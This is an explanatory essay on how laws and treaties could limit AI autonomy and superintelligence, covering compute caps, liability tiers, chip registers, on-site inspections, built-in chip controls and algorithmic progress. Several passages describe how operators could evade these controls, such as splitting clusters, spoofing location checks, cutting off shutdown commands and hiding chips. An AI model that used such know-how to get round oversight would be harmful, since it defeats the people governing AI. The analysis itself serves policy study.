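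To find an agent's level, examiners would first give it a set of tasks with no human help. If it reached a chosen mark, it would count as level 5. If it failed, they would add approvals from a user, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it passed. Feng and colleagues outline this procedure but do not report testing it. The procedure measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, so an agent that carries on through its mistakes without ever asking for help could fail every round, and examiners could not assign it a level. The "user" in the framework may also be another AI system. The letting agency could appoint a second model as approver and still describe its agent as level 4, with no person involved.

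Osogami, a researcher at IBM, proposes regulating the number of consecutive actions an agent may take before a human steps in. If experience shows that all sequences of, say, nine actions carry very low risk, regulators could permit ten. Developers would submit a list of the actions their agent can take, a limit on how many it may take in a row, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The agent would keep count and stop at the limit.

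Osogami reports no experiment and calls his proposal a baseline for further research. The evidence would be hard to gather, since an agent with 20 possible actions can combine them into about ten trillion different sequences of ten steps. Testers could try only a tiny sample and would have to assume that the rest were similar. What counts as an action is also unclear. Osogami would leave out internal reasoning and count steps that affect the outside world, but a single step such as "run this program" could send ten thousand emails. When several agents work together, he would count their actions jointly, but he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

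*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring agency from a model's internal activity. It divides agency into preference rigidity (how firmly a system sticks to its preferences across tasks), independent operation (how far it proceeds without asking) and goal persistence (how persistently it works around obstacles). Simple classifiers called probes would measure each trait, and "agency sliders" would turn it up or down. Regulators could then set a maximum level for a given industry, or for all agents.

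Earlier researchers used such probes to read and adjust a chatbot's internal picture of its user's age, gender, education and social status. That makes the method more credible, though it is an awkward precedent for anyone worried about privacy. Boddy and Joseph have not yet shown that it works for agency. They acknowledge that it needs testing across fields and types of agent, don't claim that their three traits are sufficient, and propose no number for the ceiling. Even a perfect probe might miss what happened at the letting agency, because the scaffold, rather than the model, determines whether the software waits for a clerk's click. Anyone running their own copy of the weights could also leave the slider out.

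### Where would the law draw the line?

A ban on AI capable of causing a catastrophe would give inspectors nothing to measure until the catastrophe was under way. Nobody has found a measurable threshold for autonomy like the one nuclear inspectors use for plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb.

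A law could instead apply to systems based on how they operate when sold. A company could then sell an agent that asks permission at every step, with a setting that turns the requests off. To close that loophole, the law would have to cover what users can turn the product into. The Sanders-Casar bill does something similar for superintelligence, and Aguirre does it for autonomy. His *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* count a system as strongly autonomous if it can perform complex tasks of many steps without significant human oversight, or "can easily be made to". He gives GPT-4 as an example of a system that isn't strongly autonomous, although in 2023 a program called AutoGPT ran GPT-4 in a loop with tools.

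A ban on anything that people can easily make autonomous would cover most capable general-purpose models, because the scaffold that makes a model autonomous is only ordinary software. It would become a ban on capability, which is no easier to define than autonomy. That is a good reason to look for a substitute that inspectors can count.

### Aguirre's substitute

In the chapter *How to not build AGI* of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes combining compute caps with legal liability. He fears systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, which he calls the triple intersection. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a small language model is general but neither autonomous nor very capable. He would regulate systems more strictly the more of these properties they have.

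| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing that risk stays within set bounds, a kill switch that nobody can remove, and other safeguards |
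| 4 | Any model above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Only tier 4 is an outright ban, and it requires no judgement about autonomy. The caps are 10^27 FLOP for the total computation behind a model's output, including training, and 10^20 FLOP per second for its running speed. Reaching the second cap would take 100,000 H100s at full speed. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. Aguirre argues that enforcing these rules would not need "privacy-shattering surveillance", because only a handful of large companies make the relevant chips and the checks could work without access to data or models.

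Even counting operations requires careful definitions. Under Aguirre's rules, a small model trained on a large model's answers inherits the large model's training total, which stops developers from using a small copy to evade the cap. But the inherited total depends on the model's history, so an inspector who has only the weights could not determine it.

Below the caps, Aguirre relies on lawsuits as well as licences. A developer whose system has all three properties would face strict liability, so it would have to pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could sue any of the companies responsible and leave them to divide the cost among themselves. Executives and directors would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Courts could also halt work that endangered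 the public.

Several "safe harbours" would let developers face only ordinary, fault-based liability. A developer could qualify by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive, or safe and controllable, if an agency or accredited auditor approved the argument. A "passive" system has very little ability to carry out complex tasks without direct human involvement, even after modest modification. A developer could also qualify by keeping computation to no more than a tenth of the caps, in which case credible estimates of the totals would be enough.

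This arrangement makes developers responsible for proving that their systems lack autonomy, so the state has less need to search for agents. Aguirre hopes that companies would then wait to build full artificial general intelligence (AGI) until they could make it controllable. He concedes that liability is the wrong way to prevent large-scale risks and wants licensing to take over as soon as governments can set it up.

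The Future of Life Institute, which published Aguirre's essay, later proposed a model bill that drops the test of autonomy. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would apply to developers that have conducted a training run above 10^26 FLOP. Their model must also work in at least two cognitive domains and be capable of catastrophic harm, such as a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that the model acted autonomously. A court would not have to measure autonomy, but it would still have to decide what the model was capable of.

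The bill also exempts unaffiliated companies that build someone else's model into an agent, though they would remain liable under other laws. The letting agency would therefore not be liable under this bill, whatever its agent did. The exemption refers to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never defines (it defines "frontier AI model" instead), so its scope is open to dispute.

### What the caps miss, and what they catch by mistake

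The cap of 10^27 FLOP that Aguirre proposed in 2025 would not have stopped any agent then in use because, as he noted, it was higher than the total for any existing model. He accepts that such caps are crude and unlikely to prevent dangerous AGI unless governments set them quite low, so he adds the tiers and the liability rules.

The speed cap also leaves room for many copies of a capable model to work together. Running one GPT-4-class model at roughly the pace of human thought takes between 3 × 10^14 and 3 × 10^15 FLOP per second, according to *Keep the Future Human*, so a system at the cap could run between about 33,000 and 330,000 copies at that pace. Several operators could also each run a separate system below the cap. Osogami points out that the chance that at least one agent will find a harmful shortcut rises with the number of agents trying.

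The safe harbour for low computation is a more serious gap. A system just under a tenth of both caps could be general, expert and fully autonomous, and its developer could still avoid strict liability by supplying two credible estimates. The licensing tiers would cover such a system, but officials would have to judge its autonomy to place it in the right tier, which is what the caps were supposed to avoid.

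The caps also apply to systems that are not agents, including a very large model built for a single branch of science. A popular chatbot might also exceed the speed limit. Aguirre defines speed by the computation behind each successive output, but for a model running steadily he suggests approximating it by the speed of the whole cluster. By that measure, a service giving separate answers to half a million people at once could exceed 10^20 FLOP per second even if each answer took very little computation.

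Fixed thresholds cover more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP, Aguirre's reporting threshold, by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, concludes that regulators must either cope with large numbers of models or raise their thresholds over time. But better methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability, and Aguirre allows that governments may have to lower his caps, or that computation may stop being a useful measure.

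*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that regulators use thresholds to identify models that may be risky, then examine those models directly before deciding what to require. Some mistakes are tolerable under this approach, because a harmless model above the threshold would only undergo an unnecessary examination. A ban based on a threshold would stop that model altogether, but would still allow the letting agency's agent, which is far below every threshold, to keep paying the plumber.

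## What inspections and chip controls would a ban require?

The letting agency's machine has only eight chips, so it would also fall outside the monitoring required by the draft superintelligence agreement. The draft, by Scher and colleagues, requires monitoring for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, a unit of hardware capacity equal to one Nvidia H100. It would let anyone train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP without telling the authorities. Officials would have to approve training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and could monitor them, and larger runs would be prohibited. To enforce these limits, governments would need to track nearly all of the world's AI chips from manufacture to disposal.

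### From the factory to the scrapyard

Inspectors would start by monitoring the plants that make AI processors and their high-speed memory, and then testing, packaging and assembly. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The US and China could also cap the number of chips made each year, so that no country could stockpile them and then leave the treaty.

AI chips are easiest to monitor at the factory. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the advanced processors they contain, mostly using a production process that probably only two or three plants support. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China's emerging domestic supply chain complicates monitoring.

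The treaty's technical body would need 14 days' notice before anyone shipped the hospital's chips, and it would have to approve the transfer, which inspectors could observe. It would normally approve sales between member countries and refuse sales to outsiders. The rules for chip-making machines would be stricter. Even a sale to another member would need the agreement of both the US and China, because a country that left the treaty could keep using the machines for many years, while chips typically last only a few.

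With 24 chips, the hospital would be over the limit. It could still own the servers, but it would probably have to put them in a monitored data centre and use them over a network, as cloud customers already do. If it had ordered two servers, it would have had exactly 16 chips and could have kept them in the basement. The government would record the location, type and quantity of the 24 chips in a register, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days.

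Officials would treat a broken chip as a working one until they had certified its destruction. Nobody could salvage its parts without permission. Governments might even buy broken chips at a reduced price to keep anyone from repairing them for use at an unmonitored site.

### Plan A and the rules already in force

Plan A would monitor chips in much the same way, but to enforce a slowdown rather than a halt. *AI 2040*, by a group of forecasters at the AI Futures Project, presents the plan as a deal that the US and China reach in 2029 to delay superintelligence until 2040. The two countries would let AI become more capable under a ceiling that they raised together, whereas Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten whose author wrote some of the plan's text, lists the plan's chip rules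 and compares them with American rules from January 2026.

Those American rules came out of a trade decision made a month earlier. In December 2025, President Trump announced that US companies could sell high-end AI chips to China if the US government received 25% of the revenue, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025).

| Stage | Draft superintelligence agreement | Plan A | US conditions, January 2026 |
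|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | Inspectors monitor production from fabrication to assembly | Factories register and accept inspections | An outside laboratory confirms that the chips are no faster than reported |
| Sale | The technical body approves every transfer | Buyers register, and need permission to resell | Chipmakers identify their customers and show that those customers identify theirs |
| Data centre | Continuous monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents | Registration, inspections and strong protection against hacking | Chipmakers certify the physical security of their customers' customers |
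| Use | Inspectors check for prohibited training | Operators publish basic facts about training runs and prove which code they run | Customers certify that they won't disclose the weights of models trained on the chips without informing the US government |
| Shutdown | Operators switch chips off if checks fail; remote deactivation is an option | Either country can halt the chips | None listed |

The blog's author argues that the US conditions already go a substantial part of the way to Plan A. That is fair for the rules on sales, but much less so for what happens after a sale. The US conditions rely on checks and promises by companies, and don't place inspectors in data centres or give any government an off switch. Because they are conditions on exports, they also don't apply to data centres in the US.

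It is not certain that US technology controls will last. On 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* said they could move toward deal-making with China or toward stricter enforcement, but that a middle path was more likely than either.

### Why 16 chips?

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, running at half their top speed in low-precision arithmetic, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the supervised band begins, and two years to reach 10^24, where the prohibited band begins. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so few hobbyists would exceed either threshold by accident.

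A higher limit would let unmonitored clusters reach 10^24 FLOP sooner, while a lower one would require inspectors to look for even smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and suggest that governments might have to lower the limit to eight. American export policy has used much higher limits. In 2025, former officials suggested cutting the largest licence-free order from 1,700 H100s to perhaps 500, according to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*.

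The limit applies to capacity, so an owner reaches it with fewer chips as chips become faster. The draft also limits a cluster's total memory. It counts chips in separate buildings together if a fast link connects them or they work on the same task. Without the rule on separate buildings, a company could split a large cluster among ten sites with 16 chips each. If the sites could work together efficiently, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about ten weeks. The draft prohibits research into training methods that would make splitting the work this way practical.

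### Finding chips that are already in use

Many AI chips left the factory before treaty inspectors could record them. Scher and colleagues set deadlines by cluster size and think governments could find the largest clusters within days. The power figures in the table are based on 700 watts per chip and exclude cooling.

| H100-equivalents | Power for the chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | How inspectors could find the cluster | Deadline |
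|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | Under 3 hours | Easily, from its size and power supply | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Probably with satellites and other intelligence | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Sales records, interviews and inspections; satellites help only somewhat | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 117 days | Undercover purchases, monitoring of the black market and payments to owners who come forward | Day 100 |
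| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | The same methods, but even inspections become unreliable | Year 2 |

A large data centre needs substations and transmission lines and gives off a lot of heat, all of which satellites can detect. Inspectors might visit aluminium smelters, which use comparable amounts of electricity, to check that nobody had converted one into a data centre. A cluster of 16 chips uses only about as much power as a home charger for an electric car, so officials would have to find it through sales records or a tip from someone who knew about it.

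The deadlines would give some clusters time to finish a prohibited run before officials had to find them. A cluster of 9,000 chips, just below the first cut-off, could finish one in about 31 hours, but officials would have until day 10 to find it. The deadline is better matched to a cluster of 100 chips, which would need 117 days and should be found by day 100. The draft is also inconsistent. Article V gives countries 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above the limit, while the timetable in the appendix allows two years for the smallest.

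Smuggling makes the search harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. At 16 per site, even 100,000 chips would fill 6,250 sites, all within the limit. The draft forbids splitting up clusters to evade monitoring, but officials would first have to find enough of the sites to see that they belonged together.

The AI Futures Project expects to trace 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The US and China would then move nearly all of these into licensed data centres that the other side could audit. If a country had two million H100-equivalents (an invented figure), it could still hide the remaining 1.5%, or 30,000 chips, which is within the range Barnett gives for training a frontier model. Those chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about nine hours.

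Plan A can tolerate 30,000 hidden chips better than the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues can. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country with that many chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage through AI that rapidly improves itself, and it wants Plan A to have achieved its aims by then. The draft agreement would prohibit even a single training run above 10^24 FLOP for as long as the halt lasted, and a country with 30,000 hidden chips could complete one in less than a day.

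### What inspectors would do on site

Countries could start with simple inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that international inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed.

Counting chips does not show what they are doing, so the draft also allows inspectors to measure power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and officials could rerun some of the declared work to check. Methods for doing this without exposing private data are a separate problem. Inspectors could also take the cruder step of replacing the fast cables between chips with slow ones. With 2025 methods, training requires much faster connections than inference does, so the chips could still run finished models but not carry out large training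 runs. Better training methods could weaken this barrier.

If none of these checks gave enough assurance, the operator would have to turn the chips off, and inspectors would keep confirming that they stayed off. Some American industries already have permanent inspectors. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two at each commercial nuclear power plant, and that slaughterhouses cannot operate without government inspectors on site.

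The rules for medium-sized training runs are more intrusive. A university lab with 24 H100s would exceed 10^22 FLOP in about five days. Before a run could start, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to visit the site and approve the run in writing. The technical body would get supervised access to all training code and data, and the lab could use only methods from an approved list. The technical body could exempt safe uses such as medical technology, but researchers would still need an international body to agree that their work qualified.

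Military and intelligence sites could get lighter treatment, with more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues say some governments would find the treaty harder to accept without this flexibility, but that the difference might look unfair. Lighter treatment would also make inspections less effective against covert state-backed projects in member countries, which they name as one of the two main threats to the treaty.

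For sites that a country has not declared, the draft provides challenge inspections:

1. A member presents credible information about a suspicious site and requests an inspection.
2. The Executive Council, which initially consists of the US and China, has to agree unanimously. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own soil.
3. The host country has 24 hours to grant access. In the meantime, officials may keep the site under surveillance and search people and vehicles leaving it.
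4. A team that both the inspected country and the requesting country have approved enters the site and reports only what bears on the treaty.

The searches in the third step matter because chips are easy to move. A thousand H100s fit into 125 servers, which workers could load onto lorries in well under a day. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year on any member's territory. That might be enough for a few suspected data centres, but hardly for thousands of sites with 16 chips each, so foreign inspectors would have to rely on local authorities to find the small sites.

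### Controls built into the chip

On-site inspection is expensive, and many of its defenders hope that controls built into chips will eventually replace some of it. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) distinguishes between controlling where hardware goes and changing its design so that it helps to enforce the rules. The four built-in controls discussed most often are location checks, lists of permitted connections, metered licences and remote shutdown.

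**Location checks** use the speed of light. Suppose an exporter has a licence to sell a chip to a company in Singapore. A trusted server there sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server and can't be in Beijing, which is about 4,500 kilometres away. A slow answer proves little, because networks are often slow. Someone who extracted the key could also leave a cheap computer in Singapore to answer in the chip's place.

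*Compute Policy*, from the think tank IAPS, describes a "reasonably tamper-proof" design for location checks that works on existing chips. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests following up suspicious results with video or an on-site inspection. It notes that delay-based checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

**Lists of permitted connections** would limit which chips can work together. Each chip would store the identities of, say, seven others and block high-speed data exchange with any chip not on the list. The owner could use the group of eight to run a finished model, but could not efficiently combine a thousand such groups for a large training run. Slow cables have a similar effect without new hardware, but inspectors have to check that nobody replaces them. The lists are still at the design stage, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms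 for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) identifies the variety of chips and network layouts as an open challenge for such controls.

**Metered licences** work like prepaid electricity. The chip generates a random number, and the owner sends it to a licensing authority. The authority returns a digitally signed permit containing the same number and an allowance of, for example, 10^21 FLOP. The chip checks the signature, counts its operations and stops when it has used up the allowance. An H100 at full speed would use up 10^21 FLOP in just under 12 days. A permit could not be reused, because the chip generates a new number for each request.

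Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of independent "security blocks" into each chip to check permits for a set amount of computation, so that an attacker who disabled one block would still face the others. The design uses standard circuit components, but it is a proposal for future chips. A meter would also record only the total computation, not its purpose. A thousand chips with a combined allowance of 10^24 FLOP could use it to train a model or to run one that answers letters.

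**Remote shutdown** could work through licensing, since an authority could stop a chip by refusing to renew its permit. An owner can block an "off" command by unplugging the network cable, but a chip that needs regular permits will still stop when its current one expires. Short permits allow a faster shutdown but make every data centre dependent on the authority. If permits lasted an hour, an hour-long failure at the licensing office could stop every chip under the scheme.

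Plan A would eventually let either the US or China halt the chips at any time, and would use cruder kill switches until the technology is ready. The AI Futures Project calls this standoff "mutually assured compute destruction". *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* explains that each side could destroy the other's computing power if it accepted the loss of its own. One proposal would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that this treats sovereign countries as convenient geography, and that vulnerability does not necessarily produce stability. He has a point, especially in a crisis, when each government might fear that the other was about to act first.

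*Building the Pause Button*, by the campaign group PauseAI, reports that the ASML lithography machines used to make chips already have remote kill switches, mainly in case China invades Taiwan. Switching off these machines would stop them from making new chips but would not affect chips that customers already had.

Hardware for verifying how chips are used is at the pilot stage. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo describes a pilot that taps network traffic on one rack of Nvidia H200s so that verifiers can recompute the work. Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate by Aarne and colleagues (2024) that controls able to resist covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Scher and colleagues think retrofitting existing chips might take only one or two years if governments already know where the chips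 are. Governments could add location tracking sooner through firmware updates, but owners could decline the updates, and current chips are probably not secure against attacks by states.

In 2025, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Foster planned a bill to require verification technology on advanced US-made chips, Steptoe reported. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government keep track of chip sales and use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures. For the next few years, though, enforcement would depend mostly on people with access to the buildings where the chips are housed.

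### How far nuclear safeguards are a model

The International Atomic Energy Agency runs the closest existing system. According to figures that Scher and colleagues quote, it monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras (an average of about two per facility), 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals.

Monitoring large data centres might take a similar amount of equipment. Nvidia's NVL72 server holds 72 chips, so inspectors would need about 1,400 seals to seal every server in a data centre with 100,000 chips. The agency's 23,000 seals would cover about 16 such data centres. The number of small clusters would be a bigger problem, because even a site with 17 H100s would need monitoring.

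The comparison with nuclear inspections fails in more important ways once inspectors are inside a facility. A seal on a container of plutonium is useful because the material is meant to stay in place. An intact seal on chips would show that nobody had removed them, but not what they had computed while running all day. Inspectors would also need different instruments, because radiation sensors respond to a physical property of nuclear material, whereas a chip gives off heat whether it is training a forbidden model or helping a hospital read scans.

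Nuclear safeguards have also had failures that would be unacceptable under a ban on superintelligence. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea joined it but later left and built them too. The treaty still gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear-armed states. Scher and colleagues apply a much stricter standard to their own draft, because they regard a single superintelligence, built by anyone, as a danger comparable to a large-scale thermonuclear war.

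## Would monitoring have to spread to ordinary computers?

The draft agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored because Scher and colleagues think they are too slow to train anything dangerous. That judgement assumes 2025 training methods, but researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. This trend, known as algorithmic progress, gives critics their strongest technical objection to a ban. If it continues, inspectors trying to keep a capability out of reach will have to monitor smaller and smaller machines, eventually including home computers.

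### How quickly small machines catch up

Suppose a capability takes C0 FLOP to train today, and better methods divide that number by r every year. After t years it takes

C(t) = C0 / r^t

On the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, so a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today requires 200 times more compute than they can supply in that time. If the compute required falls by a factor of r each year, they could produce the capability in a year-long run after t = ln 200 / ln r years. This is 4.8 years if r is 3, 3 years if r is 6, and 1.3 years if r is 60. Such a run would be illegal without approval, but no inspector would be monitoring the machine.

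The table gives the number of years until 16 H100s could train a capability in a one-year run.

| FLOP needed today | r = 3 | r = 6 | r = 20 | r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 10^26 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10^27 | 6.9 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 10^28 | 9.0 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 2.4 |

Models trained with around 10^26 FLOP already exist, and Barnett does not count existing models as catastrophically dangerous, so the second row is not disastrous for a ban on superintelligence. Nobody knows which row, if any, superintelligence belongs in.

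Governments could keep lowering the limit. At r = 3, a 16-chip limit would have to fall to five chips after one year and below one after two and a half. At r = 60, it would have to fall below one chip in about eight months. If a home graphics card is assumed to have a tenth of an H100's speed, it could train the 10^26 capability in a year-long run after about nine years at r = 3, or six at r = 6. Barnett thinks controls on computation would probably become infeasible once a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

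A ban on autonomous operation would run into small machines much sooner, since the letting agency's eight chips can already run an agent.

### Where the three rates come from

Scher and colleagues use the lowest rate, 3. It comes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of pre-training, which used data from 2012 to 2023. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

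The middle rate comes from a more recent paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Ho and colleagues (2025) put many AI tests on a single scale so they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They then estimated how much of the models' improvement came from better software rather than more computation. According to Epoch AI's summary, reaching the same capability takes around six times less training computation each year.

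The highest rate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Aaron Scher, who wrote it, also co-wrote the draft agreement. For each level of capability, he fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less computation than any earlier model. On an average weighted by his own judgement, the computation needed fell about 60-fold a year, while the median was 16-fold. He expected a fall of about 20-fold the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

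A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post objected that the result depends on a few models. In the commenter's view, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 used enormous amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods, so any later model that matched them looked like a great advance. Scher replied that capability levels without those models also show steep falls, by a factor of roughly 16 to 26 a year.

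The objection affects the choice of r in the formula. If a regulator takes C0 from a wasteful model, a high r is appropriate, because the first efficient competitor will cut the cost sharply. If C0 comes from an efficient model, much of that saving has already happened, and using r = 60 would count it twice.

### How much computation frontier models use

Anthropic published new evidence on C0 in December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by its chief science officer, Kaplan, gives the company's record of pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

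Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said outsiders had generally overestimated these figures. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he attributed much of the recent capability gains to better algorithms and thinks progress may speed up as AI does more of the research. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulation begin at 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26.

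The disclosure brings the date closer. If a capability needs 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^26, 16 H100s can train it 2.1 years sooner at r = 3, or 1.3 years sooner at r = 6. It may also mean that r is higher than people thought, since overestimating the computation behind recent models leads to underestimating how much methods have improved. But McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, which makes Claude a poor starting point for r = 60.

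In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, a pseudonymous user called the figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying computation. Vladimir Nesov replied that the claim covers most Claude models but perhaps not the strongest. He guessed that the first version of Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that newer methods would cut the compute needed for an equally good model to about 10^26 FLOP. Nesov is an outsider, and McCandlish had just said that outsiders usually guess too high.

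### What the formula leaves out

Memory may limit a small cluster before speed does. Sixteen H100s hold 1,280 gigabytes, and Barnett puts the weights of the top open-weight models at around 1,000 gigabytes. The cluster could therefore run such a model but not train it by ordinary methods, because during training the chips must also store working values that take up several times as much space as the weights. Owners could keep some of this data in slower memory, which would make training much slower, or train a smaller model.

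Experiments also take computation, and a treaty would reduce the amount available. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the pace of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by research computation to the power 0.45. If a treaty cut research computation to a hundredth and left labour unchanged, progress in this model would be about eight times slower. An r of 6 would drop to about 1.25, and the three years in the table would become more than 20. But AI systems could supply research labour too, and a hundredfold increase in labour would more than make up for the loss.

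The equation is a simplification, and its exponents are uncertain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also treats algorithmic progress as dependent on investment in computation. If this is right, r is partly a product of the race that a treaty would stop, so the historical rate would be a poor guide to progress under a ban.

Many improvements bring large gains only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a real example: the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, has an advantage over its predecessor that grows with the size of the run. The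 owner of a small cluster would therefore gain less from such discoveries than the average rate of improvement suggests.

These omissions mostly make the formula too pessimistic about a ban, but ignoring sudden breakthroughs makes it too optimistic. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary computation by 7.2 times, nearly two years' progress at r = 3. A steady decline would give governments time to notice that a limit was failing, but a jump of that size might give them very little warning.

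### Training on many small machines

A developer could also combine many small clusters. In an ordinary training run, the chips exchange results after almost every step, so they need very fast connections. In distributed training, each site can train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites share and merge their changes over a slower connection, then continue. The sites exchange far less data, but each usually needs enough memory for the model, and the copies diverge between exchanges.

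The largest successful decentralised training run so far reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, according to Astral Codex Ten, and it used specialised AI chips in different places rather than home computers. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year (r = 6), a run of that size could reach today's frontier capabilities in less than four years.

Phones and laptops are much less suitable for training AI, because they have little memory and slow connections. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. The blog's author can just about imagine the Chinese government enlisting that many devices, but not in secret.

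That answer is good for 2026 but gets weaker with time, because after two years the same capability would need only 0.6–1.1% of today's devices at r = 3, and 0.1–0.3% at r = 6. The number of devices will also grow. At current rates, the total computing power of consumer hardware would double by the mid-2030s, and an AI-driven economic boom could make that happen sooner.

If production were on course to double, Plan A would have governments put consumer chips under a cap-and-trade system, have them redesigned so that they can't train AI, or do both. According to Astral Codex Ten, nobody would lose a laptop or need a licence for one, though buyers might pay a tax. A redesign would be far less intrusive than monitoring, because officials could check the chips at the factory and wouldn't need to know what anyone did at home. But it might be hard to achieve, because graphics and AI training use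 much of the same arithmetic, and it wouldn't affect devices already sold.

To counter distributed training on AI chips, Barnett first suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, which the draft agreement already does. If that failed, governments could lower the size limit, ask internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, or have intelligence agencies look for the operators. Internet providers would have to examine the traffic of many innocent customers, and Barnett concedes that competent adversaries might still evade them.

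### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided they had to. The paper describes 15 ways they could lose that ability and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling (running models for longer to get better results); development of catastrophically dangerous models; release of such models; release of autonomous models |
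| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; distributed training; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; influence of AI companies; states' refusal of verification; lack of deterrence |

All the developments in the first row involve knowledge or files, which people can easily copy. A determined search might find the chips that governments have lost track of, but nobody can take back a better training method once it has spread.

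Barnett also argues that if research restrictions fail, distributed training and algorithmic progress can continue, and either could produce a catastrophically dangerous model on unmonitored hardware. Lost chips make this worse by giving people more places to train. Once such a model existed, monitoring would have to extend to the small clusters that could run it.

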